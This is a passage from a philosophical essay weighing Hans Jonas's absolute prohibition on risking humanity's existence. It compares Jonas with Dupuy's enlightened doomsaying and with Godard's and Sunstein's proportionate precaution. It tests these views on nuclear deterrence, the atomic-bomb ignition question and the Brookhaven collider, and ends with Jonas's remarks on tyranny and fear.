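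Dupuy dislikes the word "certain", although the French subtitle of his 2002 book means "When the impossible is certain". In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy (2020) calls it absurd to say that people are most likely to avoid a catastrophe if they hold it to be certain. Certainty concerns what somebody knows, while he wants people to regard the catastrophe as *necessary*, meaning that it can't fail to happen. Oedipus met his father at the crossroads by chance, for example, but the audience sees the killing as his fate. The distinction is clear in a theatre because the audience already knows the ending, but it is harder to maintain in real life, since anyone who thinks an event can't fail to happen will presumably expect it to happen.

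### The prophecy that defeats itself

Unlike the growth forecast, a forecast of doom that people act on has no fixed point. If Noah's neighbours believe him and save themselves, his prophecy was false and the future was not fixed. If the future had been fixed, the ark would have been useless. Announcing that everyone will be safe doesn't help either, because people may then take no precautions and drown. So if prevention is going to succeed, nobody who understands the situation can believe the forecast as a fixed truth.

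This didn't trouble Jonas, who thought that prophecies of doom are warnings, meant to prevent what they predict. He defended alarmists whose disasters never came by saying that "To have been wrong may have been their merit." Dupuy thinks mere warnings aren't enough, because people don't believe them.

In the 2003 text, Dupuy answers that prevention must never be perfect. The picture of the future should be repellent and credible enough to make people act to prevent it, "à un accident près" (but for an accident). He gives the accident a very small probability, ε. Because prevention fails with probability ε, he writes, it succeeds with probability 1 − ε. In ordinary probability theory this is trivial and would also hold if ε were zero. Dupuy says that in projected time it does not hold if ε is zero. If nothing could go wrong, the future would no longer contain the catastrophe, so people would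 have nothing to fear and would stop preventing it.

This makes some sense, since people do grow careless about dangers that seem to have gone. But an ordinary tree of possible futures can represent a small remaining chance of disaster, and Dupuy had said that people aren't moved by mere chances. He therefore denies that the accident is a separate branch and says it is already part of the one real future, like a slip of the pen. But if it really is, the catastrophe will happen and prevention will fail.

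By 2020, Dupuy was describing a future that combines the catastrophe with its avoidance, as a particle in quantum mechanics can be in a combination of two states. He also said that such a future can't have probabilities, although his earlier ε was a probability. He compares a good prophecy of doom to a court ruling printed with a dissenting opinion, in which the majority announces that all will be well and the minority keeps the disaster in view. This is appealing advice on how to warn people, but it doesn't solve the paradox. Humanity will either survive or not, and the people in the story still have to decide which outcome they believe in.

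### The example of nuclear deterrence

Dupuy thinks the Cold War shows how the prospect of a catastrophe can protect people from it. Each side left its own population exposed to the other's missiles and threatened to retaliate if attacked. He reports two arguments that this couldn't have worked. The first is that the threat wasn't credible, because a leader whose country already lay in ruins would gain nothing from retaliating and might end the human race. The second is that deterrence normally needs a few failures, as when seeing some burglars go to prison discourages others. Nuclear deterrence would have to work perfectly, because its first failure could be its last, but without any failures nothing would remind people to be afraid.

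Some strategists replied that the weapons deter simply by existing. Dupuy cites the philosopher David Lewis, who said in effect that sensible people don't tease a tiger. Nuclear war then becomes a kind of fate, which brings back the paradox, because deterrence is meant to avoid that fate.

Dupuy's solution relies on the near misses. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, explained humanity's survival by saying "We lucked out", and took the near misses as evidence that deterrence didn't work. Dupuy counts 25 or 30 of them and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In his view, each was an accident that could have led to nuclear war, and together they kept that war real enough to frighten people. Leaders had to stay close enough to war to remember the danger, but far enough away to avoid it.

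Dupuy mocks people who credit deterrence with keeping the peace, comparing them to a man who throws powder from a train window to keep elephants off the line and takes the absence of elephants as proof that it works. The same objection applies to his own theory. Leaders can also learn only from near misses they hear about. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and the public didn't learn of it until after the Cold War. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 fits Dupuy's theory better, because it frightened both governments into setting up a hotline and agreeing to a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year.

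A small ε also adds up over the years, so Rendall thinks deterrence is bound to fail eventually. In 2010 Dupuy accepted that humanity might escape the catastrophe for a very long time, but not forever. In the 2023 introduction he thinks people may be able to put it off indefinitely. For that to be likely, the yearly danger would have to keep shrinking towards zero, but by his own reasoning the fear that prevents the catastrophe would then shrink too.

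According to the chapter summaries of *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy concludes that nuclear deterrence can be rational and effective, but that merely possessing nuclear weapons is a "moral abomination". Jonas's prohibition supports the moral judgment, because such deterrence protects people only by keeping humanity permanently at stake.

### Godard's charge of inconsistency

In *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme* (2006), the French economist Olivier Godard discusses several kinds of catastrophism, especially those of Jonas and Dupuy, and finds a "lack of self-consistency" in them. This charge is easy to make against Dupuy, since he asks people to regard an event as inevitable and also to prevent it.

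*Diabolical Diagramming* (Shores, 2022) offers a technical reply, based on a careful reconstruction of projected time. Suppose that on Monday people say, "By Friday the catastrophe will necessarily have happened." In Dupuy's theory, whether this is true depends on when somebody says it. It can be true on Monday and, if Friday arrives safely, false from Friday onwards. It is never true and false at the same moment, so Dupuy doesn't contradict himself. But if the statement can be true on Monday even though no catastrophe ever follows, people learn very little from it about what will happen that week and have much less reason to be afraid.

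A better reply is that people don't have to believe the catastrophe is certain. Dupuy writes that they should believe in fate exactly as they believe in a fiction. Office workers in a fire drill walk down the stairs as if the building were burning, and nobody calls them inconsistent. This reply also fits Dupuy's view, reported by Shores, that a theory of time must be consistent and useful but need not be true. Godard's objection then no longer defeats enlightened doomsaying, but the doctrine becomes an exercise of the imagination rather than a discovery about the future.

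Treating the catastrophe as certain also has to be useful, and it could easily go wrong. The French politician Yves Cochet wrote in 2019 that global society would certainly collapse around 2030 and that people could change its course only marginally. Dupuy condemns such forecasts because they lead people to give up, which makes disaster more likely. But a public that hears two experts call a catastrophe inevitable may not notice that one of them is trying to prompt action. Shores adds that everyone, including people who profit from fossil fuels, would have to coordinate around the same picture of the future, and that this prospect could itself be discouraging. Dupuy admits that enlightened doomsaying "is not a blueprint for political action".

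### What Dupuy adds to Jonas

Jonas asks people to act as though a possible disaster were certain, but he doesn't ask them to change their forecasts. He uses fear to find out what is worth protecting. Dupuy wants the disaster to feel real as well, because he thinks people won't act on a rule about something they don't believe in.

The two approaches also suit different situations. Jonas tells people to refuse a gamble, which is a clear instruction if the gamble hasn't started. If the physicists of 1945 had cancelled the first atomic test, it could not have set fire to the atmosphere, even by accident, and there would have been no danger left to keep in view through projected time. Dupuy's method is more useful for dangers that people already live with and have to control year after year, such as a warming climate or nuclear arsenals.

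Dupuy's proposal offers less help with humanity's essence. In *Les rêves de la raison* (2004), he discusses nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, and complains that its deepest effects can't be described in the language of risk. A risk requires a harm, some idea of its likelihood, and a population that would suffer it, and a gradual blurring of the line between living things and machines provides none of these. He mentions artificial intelligence only in passing, as an early step in a project that treats minds and living things as machines, first copying them and then intervening in them as an engineer would. Jonas had similar worries, but Dupuy says that nobody can simply call such effects good or bad, which makes it hard to see how people could picture them as a catastrophe.

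### A justification or a psychology?

Most of what Dupuy adds to the prohibition is motivation. His method makes a danger vivid to people who already want to avoid it, much as a photograph of diseased lungs may help a smoker quit. It doesn't establish which dangers are well grounded, or why no benefit, however large, could justify even a tiny risk.

Dupuy has other arguments that might fill the gap. He doubts that people can really care about anonymous future generations, and thinks their duty concerns the fate of humanity, and therefore themselves. He argues that closing off the future would destroy the meaning of everything humanity had already done. This may be true of unfinished projects, such as a cathedral that nobody is left to complete. But a concert isn't worthless because it ends, and humanity will presumably end one day whatever people do. If that end wiped out all meaning, refusing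 to gamble would only delay the loss.

His use of *moral luck*, the idea that moral judgement can depend on how things happen to turn out, fits the prohibition even less well. In Dupuy's first example, people judge a drunk driver who skids over a pedestrian crossing far more harshly if a child was on it. His second comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. The painter Gauguin leaves his family for Tahiti, and only his later success or failure can show whether he was justified. Dupuy thinks the same is true of humanity's choice of technological development. But then people who gambled with humanity and won would be justified, whereas Jonas held that they did wrong as soon as they took the risk.

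In the 2004 text, Dupuy concedes that logic alone can't motivate anyone and that readers are free to see his treatment of time as a conjuring trick. He also confesses his belief that humanity can't limit itself without something that truly transcends it. Readers who share that belief may see it as a basis for an absolute prohibition. For everyone else, Dupuy's method can strengthen the will to obey the prohibition, but the reason to obey it has to come from Jonas or elsewhere.

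## The case for proportionate precaution

Critics of Jonas's prohibition often favour caution. Olivier Godard, who found both Jonas and Dupuy inconsistent, thinks governments should act early against possible dangers, without waiting for proof. But he also wants their measures to be provisional and proportionate, so that officials can tighten or drop them as the evidence changes and nobody gives up more than the danger justifies. Jonas's prohibition has no such limit. It forbids any action that puts humanity at stake, whatever the consequences of refusing. His critics answer that refusing can be dangerous too, and that people can't decide what to do by a rule that leaves this out.

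### Precaution in law and in Jonas

Jonas's book gave the precautionary principle a philosophical basis, but lawmakers were already using the idea. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) dates the German version, the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (principle of care in advance), to the mid-1970s, a few years before Jonas's book appeared.

The principle then spread through international agreements, in versions of very different strength. Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982), if people don't fully understand the harm an activity might do, it "should not proceed". The Rio Declaration (1992) is much milder. It bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary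 Principle*, point out that a government can comply with this while doing nothing, as long as it gives some reason other than uncertainty.

Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, thinks the legal precautionary principle and Jonas's principle are much further apart than people assume. Lawmakers treat uncertainty as temporary, so they adopt provisional measures and expect to adjust them as scientists learn more. Jonas thought the uncertainty about technology's remote effects was permanent, and he imposed an absolute duty that doesn't wait for further results. Guillaume expects legal precaution to fail against today's environmental dangers because economic considerations dilute it, but he also thinks Jonas left it unclear how a democracy could put his ethics into practice.

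The European Union's ban on British beef exports shows how the legal version works. The EU imposed the ban in 1996, after scientists linked a cattle disease to a fatal brain disease in people. It lifted the ban three years later, once Britain had changed which cattle it slaughtered for food and how it checked them, and did not require proof that the beef was perfectly safe.

New knowledge can also change what Jonas's rule forbids, because it can show that a danger wasn't well grounded. However, if the danger turns out to be real but small, an official applying the legal principle could relax the restrictions, especially if they were expensive, while Jonas would have to keep them as long as humanity's existence was at stake.

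### Godard's four cases

Godard's main objection is that nobody could apply Jonas's rule, even in principle. He set it out in a 2002 lecture, which appears in Godard and Lagadec (2003), *Crises et précaution*. Jonas intended his rule only for actions that could destroy humanity, so people must be able to tell these actions from all the others. Godard considers four possibilities:

- **No action could destroy humanity.** The rule then never applies.
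- **A very few actions could.** People have to work out which ones.
- **Many actions could, though not all.** Again, people have to sort them.
- **Every action could, given enough time.** The rule then forbids everything, so it can't help anyone choose.

Godard illustrates the last possibility, which sounds absurd, with the butterfly whose wingbeat causes a cyclone on the other side of the world. If human history is that sensitive to small events, any action might start a chain that ends in disaster centuries later.

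The two middle cases are the realistic ones, and Godard argues that they amount to the last. Jonas said that science would never predict the remote effects of technology. People can therefore never be certain that an action is harmless, since it may lead to disaster in a way that neither scientists nor novelists have imagined. If they are forbidden to take any action that *could* destroy humanity, they have to treat every action as if it could, which Godard calls levelling down to the worst.

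This is a strong objection to Jonas's remark that "mere possibilities" of catastrophe are unacceptable. But it depends on requiring proof that an action is harmless, and elsewhere Jonas required grounds for thinking it dangerous. Requiring some evidence of danger would put far fewer actions under suspicion than requiring proof of harmlessness. It may still miss real dangers, as may Godard's approach, since he accepts that precaution can do nothing about dangers of which people are wholly ignorant.

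Godard worried about the rule partly because he had seen others apply it to dangers that did not threaten humanity's survival. During France's scandal over HIV-contaminated blood, an official reporting to the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, argued that people should treat an unrefuted hypothesis as valid when they lack certainty. In a 1998 report, the Conseil d'État went further and described the precautionary principle as requiring proof that there was no risk. Godard traces both statements to Jonas. Applied to medicine, such a rule would have stopped almost any treatment.

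### Matching the measure to the evidence

Godard's alternative gives governments many options between doing nothing and imposing a ban. They can monitor a possible danger, pay for research, inform the public, require approval before a product goes on sale, tax it, restrict it or suspend it temporarily. They choose among these measures by considering how serious the harm could be, how scientifically plausible the danger is, how much safety the public wants, how much each measure would cost, and what benefits people would lose.

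Suppose one laboratory finds that a new plastic harms fish. That might justify more research and some monitoring of rivers. If other laboratories get the same result and somebody explains how the plastic does the damage, the government could restrict it, and eventually ban it. It might still allow the plastic in heart valves if no substitute existed. Godard suggests in *Le principe de précaution* (1998) something like a Richter scale for the state of the science, with stronger measures at each level.

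Many people demand the strictest measures when scientists know least. Godard thinks they reach this conclusion because they consider a product's risks but not its benefits. If officials ignore the benefits, the best possible result is that the product does no harm. The less they know, the more terrible possibilities they have failed to rule out, so the product looks worse. They would then impose their harshest restrictions on whatever they had studied least. Because they would do this for every new product, they would soon run out of money for dangers with better evidence behind them.

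The economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich offer one argument for being stricter early on. Some cautious savers put aside more money when they expect to learn something important later, so that they can respond to it. A society might likewise burn less fuel now if it expects to learn how dangerous warming is. Godard accepts the reasoning but thinks it rarely applies, because most precautions, such as destroying a stock of suspect medicine, use up resources, whereas burning less fuel saves them while also reducing the danger.

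His approach works well for the plastic because the government can respond to each new result. It works less well for a sudden and irreversible catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of precaution: giving up a dangerous activity, making the harm less likely, making it smaller, and repairing it afterwards. Nobody can repair extinction, and evidence strong enough to justify a ban under Godard's scheme might arrive only with the disaster. He could reply that weak evidence should be enough when the harm is so serious. But that would remove most of the steps between research and prohibition, and bring him much closer to Jonas than his criticism suggests.

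### Dangers on every side

Sunstein objects that precautions can be as dangerous as what they prevent. He argues that a strong precautionary principle is bad because it "leads in no direction at all", forbidding action, inaction and everything in between.

Nuclear power is a good example, because Rendall notes that Jonas counted reactors as well as nuclear weapons among the apocalyptic threats. A country that closes its reactors avoids the risk of an accident but may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, when coal plants still produced a good part of its electricity. A rule against every serious danger would forbid both keeping the reactors and closing them.

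Sunstein thinks people miss this because they see only some of the dangers at once. They mind losing what they have more than failing to gain something better, they assume that nature is safer than technology, and they worry most about disasters that come easily to mind. They also neglect how unlikely a disaster is, and forget that regulations have side effects. Jonas's heuristics of fear could make several of these mistakes worse. For example, someone who vividly imagines a reactor accident will probably pay too little attention to the dangers of coal dust.

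Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle that is easy to refute. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall objects that the paralysis arises only if every risk triggers the principle and the dangers of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to severe harm, and the dangers are often very unequal. With asbestos, for instance, governments waited for proof that it caused lung disease, and by the time they had that proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

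Sunstein thinks the milder versions of the precautionary principle are trivial, since everyone already agrees that governments don't need absolute proof before they act. Daniel Steel replies that even a mild version rules out decision rules that would let uncertainty block action. The history of asbestos supports Steel, because a principle can't be trivial if governments failed to follow it for decades.

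Jonas has a better defence against the charge of paralysis than most supporters of precaution, because his prohibition covers so little. A reactor accident could kill many thousands of people and make a region uninhabitable, but nobody has plausibly explained how it would end the human race. If the rule applies only to well-grounded threats to humanity, Jonas was wrong to put reactors on the list, and the minister can compare nuclear power with coal as usual. The defence is much weaker for the vaguer half of his rule, which protects humanity's essence.

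### Sunstein's narrower principle

Sunstein still wants to protect people against the worst disasters. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2005), he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which citizens may do best to follow maximin when they face a catastrophic danger and nobody can assign a probability to it. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) adds a political reason, which is that politicians have a strong incentive to delay precautions that cost money immediately and may benefit only people in the distant future.

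Governments can often avoid relying on worst cases. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and will produce benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody knows how likely any figure in that range is, but even the lowest exceeds the cost, so the government should go ahead. This method fails when a technology's harms could range from none to human extinction and its benefits from none to enormous. Sunstein thinks maximin may be appropriate in such cases, under conditions like those Rawls and Gardiner set out. He mentions climate change and artificial intelligence as possible examples.

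This is fairly close to Jonas, but Sunstein makes several exceptions. He warns against eliminating the worst case if doing so would be very costly or dangerous, create new uncertain dangers, or deprive people of large benefits, including possible "miracles". Jonas could accept the warning about new dangers if they threatened humanity too, but not the one about miracles, because his rule is meant to stop people from risking humanity for something wonderful.

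The exception for miracles is also hard to apply when nobody can estimate how likely the catastrophe is, which is when Sunstein most needs it. Without that estimate, officials can't say how large a benefit would justify the risk, so they could call almost any promising technology a possible miracle and approve it. But if they ignored benefits altogether, they might forbid a cure for a terrible disease because of a catastrophe that was never going to happen. Sunstein is less willing to accept that mistake than Jonas, who thought people could live without the cure.

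### A disaster on either side

The philosopher Neil Manson took the problem of rival dangers to its extreme. Turner and Hartzell explain that he found three parts in every version of the precautionary principle: a harm, how much people need to know about its cause, and a recommended response. Jonas's prohibition has the same three parts.

| Rule | Harm | Knowledge required | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
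| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full certainty | Don't postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement, by scientists and activists (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if its causes aren't fully established | Take precautions |
| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | A bare possibility | Take whatever measure would avoid it |
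| Jonas's prohibition | Loss of humanity's existence or essence | A well-grounded possibility | Don't take the action |

Manson criticizes the catastrophe principle. A supporter could say that burning fossil fuels might end humanity, so people must cut emissions. But Manson imagines emission cuts causing a depression that leads to nuclear war, which gives an equally good reason not to cut them. Anyone with some imagination can invent such a story about any precaution, so the principle both recommends and forbids the same thing. Godard makes a similar point about public controversies, where each side tries to show that the other's proposal could end in disaster. Once both succeed, people have to decide on some other basis.

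The two climate scenarios aren't equally well supported, although Manson is right about bare possibilities. Climate change passes Rendall's test, which requires a well-developed causal account supported by evidence. Emission cuts would lead to nuclear war only through a depression, then militarist governments, then a war between them, and there is little reason to expect that sequence if the cuts are gradual. Rendall therefore limits the rule to a few dangers, notably climate change and thermonuclear war. For most other actions, he says, people have no more reason to fear acting than abstaining.

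This also answers Nordhaus's worry that people who treated extinction as infinitely bad might start preventive wars to stop barely detectable shifts in power in the far future. Rendall points out that starting such a war is often more dangerous than not starting it.

Turner and Hartzell see a difficulty with any limit of this kind. If the slightest sign of danger is enough, the problem raised by Manson's stories returns. But if the rule requires a great deal of evidence, it no longer applies where scientists are uncertain, which is what it was for. Turner and Hartzell also complain that Jonas told people to give the prophecy of doom greater heed without saying *how much* greater.

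The complaint about evidence doesn't rule out a middle position. Courts manage with standards such as "reasonable suspicion" and "beyond reasonable doubt", though nobody can say exactly where either begins. But a vague standard causes much more trouble when slightly more evidence turns permission into an outright ban, as it does under Jonas's rule. Godard avoids such jumps by strengthening his measures gradually.

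Some real choices have a serious danger on both sides. A nuclear power that disarmed alone might tempt a rival to attack its allies, while one that keeps its weapons helps keep humanity at risk. Both dangers may meet the requirement of good grounds, and the choice then has to depend on how probable each one is.

### Would the rule forbid television?

Rendall uses Elster's case of television signals that attract hostile aliens to test how far his limit goes. Aliens might instead save humanity from some other threat, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two chances cancelled out exactly. The question is whether television stations should stop broadcasting *The Simpsons* if someone thinks, on a vague hunch, that destruction is slightly more likely.

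Rendall says the question seems absurd but shouldn't be dismissed out of hand. People may find it silly only because they are used to television, and familiarity doesn't show that television is safe. He also argues that when people lack reliable information, it is rational to use whatever they have, even a hunch.

That concession complicates his own defence of the rule. A consequentialist who counts future lives and trusts the hunch has to weigh even a minute extra chance of extinction, along with similar hunches about everything else people do. Elster gives a reason not to trust the hunch in a remark Sunstein quotes: a political scientist could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it. A tiny difference between two guesses about aliens deserves even less confidence.

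Jonas's requirement of good grounds deals with television more easily. Nobody has evidence that aliens are near enough to notice, able to make the journey, and hostile, so people can keep broadcasting without estimating a probability.

The case also shows an advantage of proportionate precaution. In 1974 astronomers used a giant radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message to a distant cluster of stars. People would have lost almost nothing if the message had not been sent, while shutting down television would deprive billions of news and entertainment. Someone who followed Godard could recommend caution about such messages and leave television alone. Jonas's prohibition takes no account of what people would lose, so if the evidence against both were the same, it would treat them alike. And if astronomers one day detected a hostile civilisation nearby, the rule could require people to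 switch off all powerful transmitters, however much they depended on them.

### Three standards for the atomic bomb

Physicists have twice had to make such a decision in practice. The first concerned whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller told a group of physicists in Berkeley that a bomb might become hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and that the reaction might spread. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the problem to Arthur Compton.

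Compton later gave two accounts of what he had required. In a 1956 memoir, he wrote that the bomb must never be made unless the calculations firmly showed that it couldn't explode the air or the sea. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", a view that matches Jonas's rule. But in 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, reported that he would have stopped the project only if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had checked Teller's work, said there had never been such a chance, because the reaction was impossible.

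A **proof of physical impossibility** would have required the physicists to show that burning air loses energy faster than it produces it at every temperature a bomb could reach. They believed they had shown this before the test in July 1945. But in a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues concluded only that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely, and recommended further work. Anyone who insisted on a strict proof would have had to postpone the test. Physics may never provide such proof, since any theory could be mistaken, so an official who always demanded it would be in the position Godard warned about.

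A numerical tolerance is easier to satisfy, but someone has to choose the number. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Leaders who expected the bomb to shorten the war could easily have accepted that. If they had also counted ten trillion future people, the expected loss would have been 30 million lives, and they would have needed a far stricter limit.

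The physicists also had to be right about the physics. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to explode with the force of about six million tons of TNT. The blast reached fifteen million tons because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. That mistake shows how hard it is to be confident of a figure like three in a million, though it doesn't mean the earlier calculation was unsound.

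Under Jonas's rule, the verdict depends on whether there were good grounds for fearing the disaster. In 1942 there probably were, because a leading physicist had described a possible mechanism and nobody had yet shown why it would fail. The rule would have forbidden a test then. By 1945 the verdict depended on how people understood Compton's figure. If it was an honest estimate that the air might really burn, the danger was small but there were good grounds for fearing it, and Jonas would have forbidden the test. If it only expressed the general point that scientists can be wrong, it gave no particular reason to expect a fire, and he could have allowed the test.

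Godard's gradual measures would have been useful in 1942, when the physicists could do more calculations before anyone built a bomb. They would not have helped on the morning of the test, because monitoring would have been pointless once the air had caught fire.

### Particle colliders

A similar question arose in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in a new collider. Some people feared that the collisions might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself and, in the worst case, consume the earth.

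Two groups of physicists assessed the danger, both using evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Moon and one another for billions of years. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon might not have survived, or astronomers would see more exploding stars. This was better evidence than the bomb's designers had, because similar collisions had already happened in nature. But the match wasn't perfect, because a strangelet from a cosmic ray would hit the Moon at enormous speed and might break apart, while one from a collider could be moving much more slowly.

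In a 2004 paper in *Risk Analysis*, the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the assessments. One group had concluded from the astronomical evidence that the chance of catastrophe was below one in fifty million. Kent multiplied this limit by the six billion people then alive, which gave an upper limit of 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit allowed 60,000. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 people. Kent calculated that to match existing policy on radiation, the risk would have to be no more than about one in a thousand trillion per year, even if future generations counted for nothing.

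These figures were upper limits, so the true danger could have been far smaller or zero. One of the groups also had theoretical reasons for thinking that a disaster was impossible, and Kent was criticizing the claim that the astronomical limits were enough by themselves. Still, his calculation shows why people can't judge a risk of "less than one in fifty million" without knowing how the limit was reached and what they are multiplying it by.

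The three standards again give different answers. The theoretical arguments came close to a proof of impossibility, but only for someone who trusted the theory. A tolerance of one in fifty million would have allowed the collider to open, but the astronomical evidence alone couldn't meet Kent's stricter one. Jonas's rule would have forbidden the collider only if the danger was well grounded, meaning that someone had good reason to think that a dangerous strangelet could exist and that the collider could make one. The physicists thought no one did, and if they were right, the rule didn't forbid the collider.

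Proportionate precaution could have been stricter here. The collider was expected to produce knowledge about the early universe, which would still have been available ten years later. Since waiting would have harmed hardly anyone, even a weak doubt might have justified more study before the machine was switched on. If it had been expected to produce a cure for cancer, patients would have died during the delay, which would have given Godard and Sunstein, but not Jonas, a reason to tolerate more danger.

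## Who may decide: fear, consent and political authority

A few physicists judged whether the atomic bomb or the Brookhaven collider could destroy the world, and everyone else had to accept their answer. Under Jonas's prohibition, a technology must be banned if the danger it poses to humanity is judged to be well-grounded, whatever people lose by the ban. Those who make that judgement and those who enforce the ban therefore have a great deal of power. Jonas saw this problem, and Hoppe (2024), in *Das „Prinzip Antworten“*, quotes his question of what force shall represent the future in the present. Some of Jonas's answers trouble even readers who share his concerns.

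### What Jonas wrote about tyranny

In the political chapters of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas asked whether capitalist or communist countries could better deal with the gradual catastrophe of growing consumption and population. He assumed that people in rich countries would have to live with less to prevent it. He doubted that they would do so voluntarily, and elected governments rarely gain votes by making people poorer.

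According to *La sabiduría del temor* (Coronel Tarancón, 2023), Jonas thought communist states had some advantages because they could produce for need instead of profit, waste less and impose unpopular measures. He also thought people accept hardship more readily when everyone shares it. He rejected Marxism's dream of a new kind of human being and wanted to keep only its frugality and discipline. He wrote in this context of a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights".

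Dinneen reports that Jonas also thought politicians might one day need something like the "noble lie" in Plato's *Republic*, which the rulers tell citizens about their origins to hold the city together. He thought they might have to hide "the principle of fear under the mask of the principle of hope". A government might, for instance, promise a future of equality and plenty so that people would accept rationing. But Jonas wondered whether politicians who told such lies would be underestimating people. "Perhaps the grim truth can also inspire," he wrote, and he called this the better hope.

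Jonas returned to the subject in 1987, when he received the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade. In *Laudatio*, the address in Jonas's honour, Spaemann (1987) said that the conditions of human survival are not up for a vote. Jonas was more concerned to defend voting. In his acceptance speech, he complained that people had taken his remark about a "spectre of tyranny" as a recommendation when he had meant it as a warning. He explained that extreme situations leave no time for slow democratic procedures, so people must not let things get that far. He wanted well-informed people with no personal interest in the outcome, and emphatically not charismatic leaders, to keep explaining the danger until public opinion changed.

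### The charge of eco-authoritarianism

Critics had reason to worry about the political implications of Jonas's argument. Dinneen cites the political theorist Kerry Whiteside, who thinks authoritarian rule follows from Jonas's reasoning, because if most people can't understand the science and don't want to consume less, the few who do understand it will have to compel the rest. Whiteside also accuses Jonas of comparing real democracies with an idealised communist state. Chacón Aguirre (2023), in *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*, is much more sympathetic to Jonas but still sees a danger of "Platonic guardianship", in which people who claim to know what is truly human rule over everyone else.

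Dinneen replies that the passages on tyranny themselves apply the heuristics of fear. In this reading, Jonas described an unpleasant form of government so that readers would change their habits while they still had a choice, as a doctor might describe amputation to a diabetic who keeps skipping treatment. Dinneen also points out that Jonas did discuss the failings of actual communist states.

The 1987 speech supports this reading and is good evidence against the view that Jonas wanted a dictatorship. But he did not rule out compulsion. A doctor who warns of amputation will still perform one if the leg gets bad enough, and Jonas wrote that the solution must come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". Dinneen accepts that Jonas regarded both compulsion and the noble lie as possible last resorts, and asks whether there has ever been a well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny.

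There is little reason to expect a dictatorship to be well informed about technology's dangers, even on Jonas's own assumptions. He thought nobody could predict the long-term effects of technology, and taking power doesn't improve anyone's foresight. Dictators may well be worse informed than elected leaders, because their subordinates are afraid to report bad news and journalists can't publish it. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president didn't admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Democratic governments also hide their mistakes, but they have more reason to fear exposure.

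A tyranny set up to enforce the rule could also break it, because the rule protects people's freedom and responsibility as well as their survival. Dinneen mentions the philosopher Marianna Gensabella Furnari, who finds the noble lie self-contradictory because it imposes a responsibility that should come from freedom.

Jonas partly answered this in the 1987 speech by distinguishing the freedom human beings have as a species, which can disappear only with them, from political freedom, which is historically rare and which people can forfeit. The distinction fits ordinary dictatorships. People in Poland and East Germany remained capable of responsibility under communism, and in 1989 they used that capacity to remove their governments. But a regime that could manage everyone's beliefs and wishes indefinitely would resemble the society in *Brave New World*, and a guardian who had to keep deceiving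 the public for centuries would be moving toward such a society.

### Fear as a means of persuasion

If Dinneen is right, Jonas used the prospect of tyranny to persuade people. Using fear to persuade is different from using it to discover what deserves protection. An imagined disaster is enough for discovery, and imagining it harms nobody. But when a government uses fear to win support for a ban, the ban burdens other people, so the danger has to be real.

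Coronel Tarancón distinguishes fear of an anticipated catastrophe from fear of a faked one, using the example of a patient with gangrene in one foot. The patient agrees to an amputation because a doctor says it will save the leg. Fear has helped the patient if the doctor is telling the truth, but if the doctor is lying, the patient loses a foot for nothing. The fear feels the same either way, so the patient needs some other reason to trust the doctor.

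Some people benefit from causing alarm. In 2002 American officials warned that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and the fear helped them win support for an invasion the next year. After the invasion, investigators found no such programme. An absolute prohibition on risking humanity's existence would make such alarms even more useful to the people who raise them. If a company convinced officials that a rival's invention threatened humanity, the officials would have to ban it, however much good it did.

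Other people have an interest in keeping the public calm. Coronel Tarancón accuses the Heartland Institute, an American think tank, of spreading false information about climate change for decades to prevent governments from acting on it. Industry lobbyists have also portrayed environmentalists as hysterical, so that alarm looks paranoid and carrying on as usual looks scientific. Such campaigns are easier than most propaganda because they only have to persuade people to keep doing what they already do.

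Of these two kinds of deception, false reassurance can do more lasting harm. If a false alarm leads to an unnecessary ban, people can lift the ban when they discover the mistake, but nobody can correct false reassurance after an extinction. This is a good reason to investigate alarms that will probably turn out to be false. It is a much weaker reason to act on them before investigating them, especially if the proposed action is a war.

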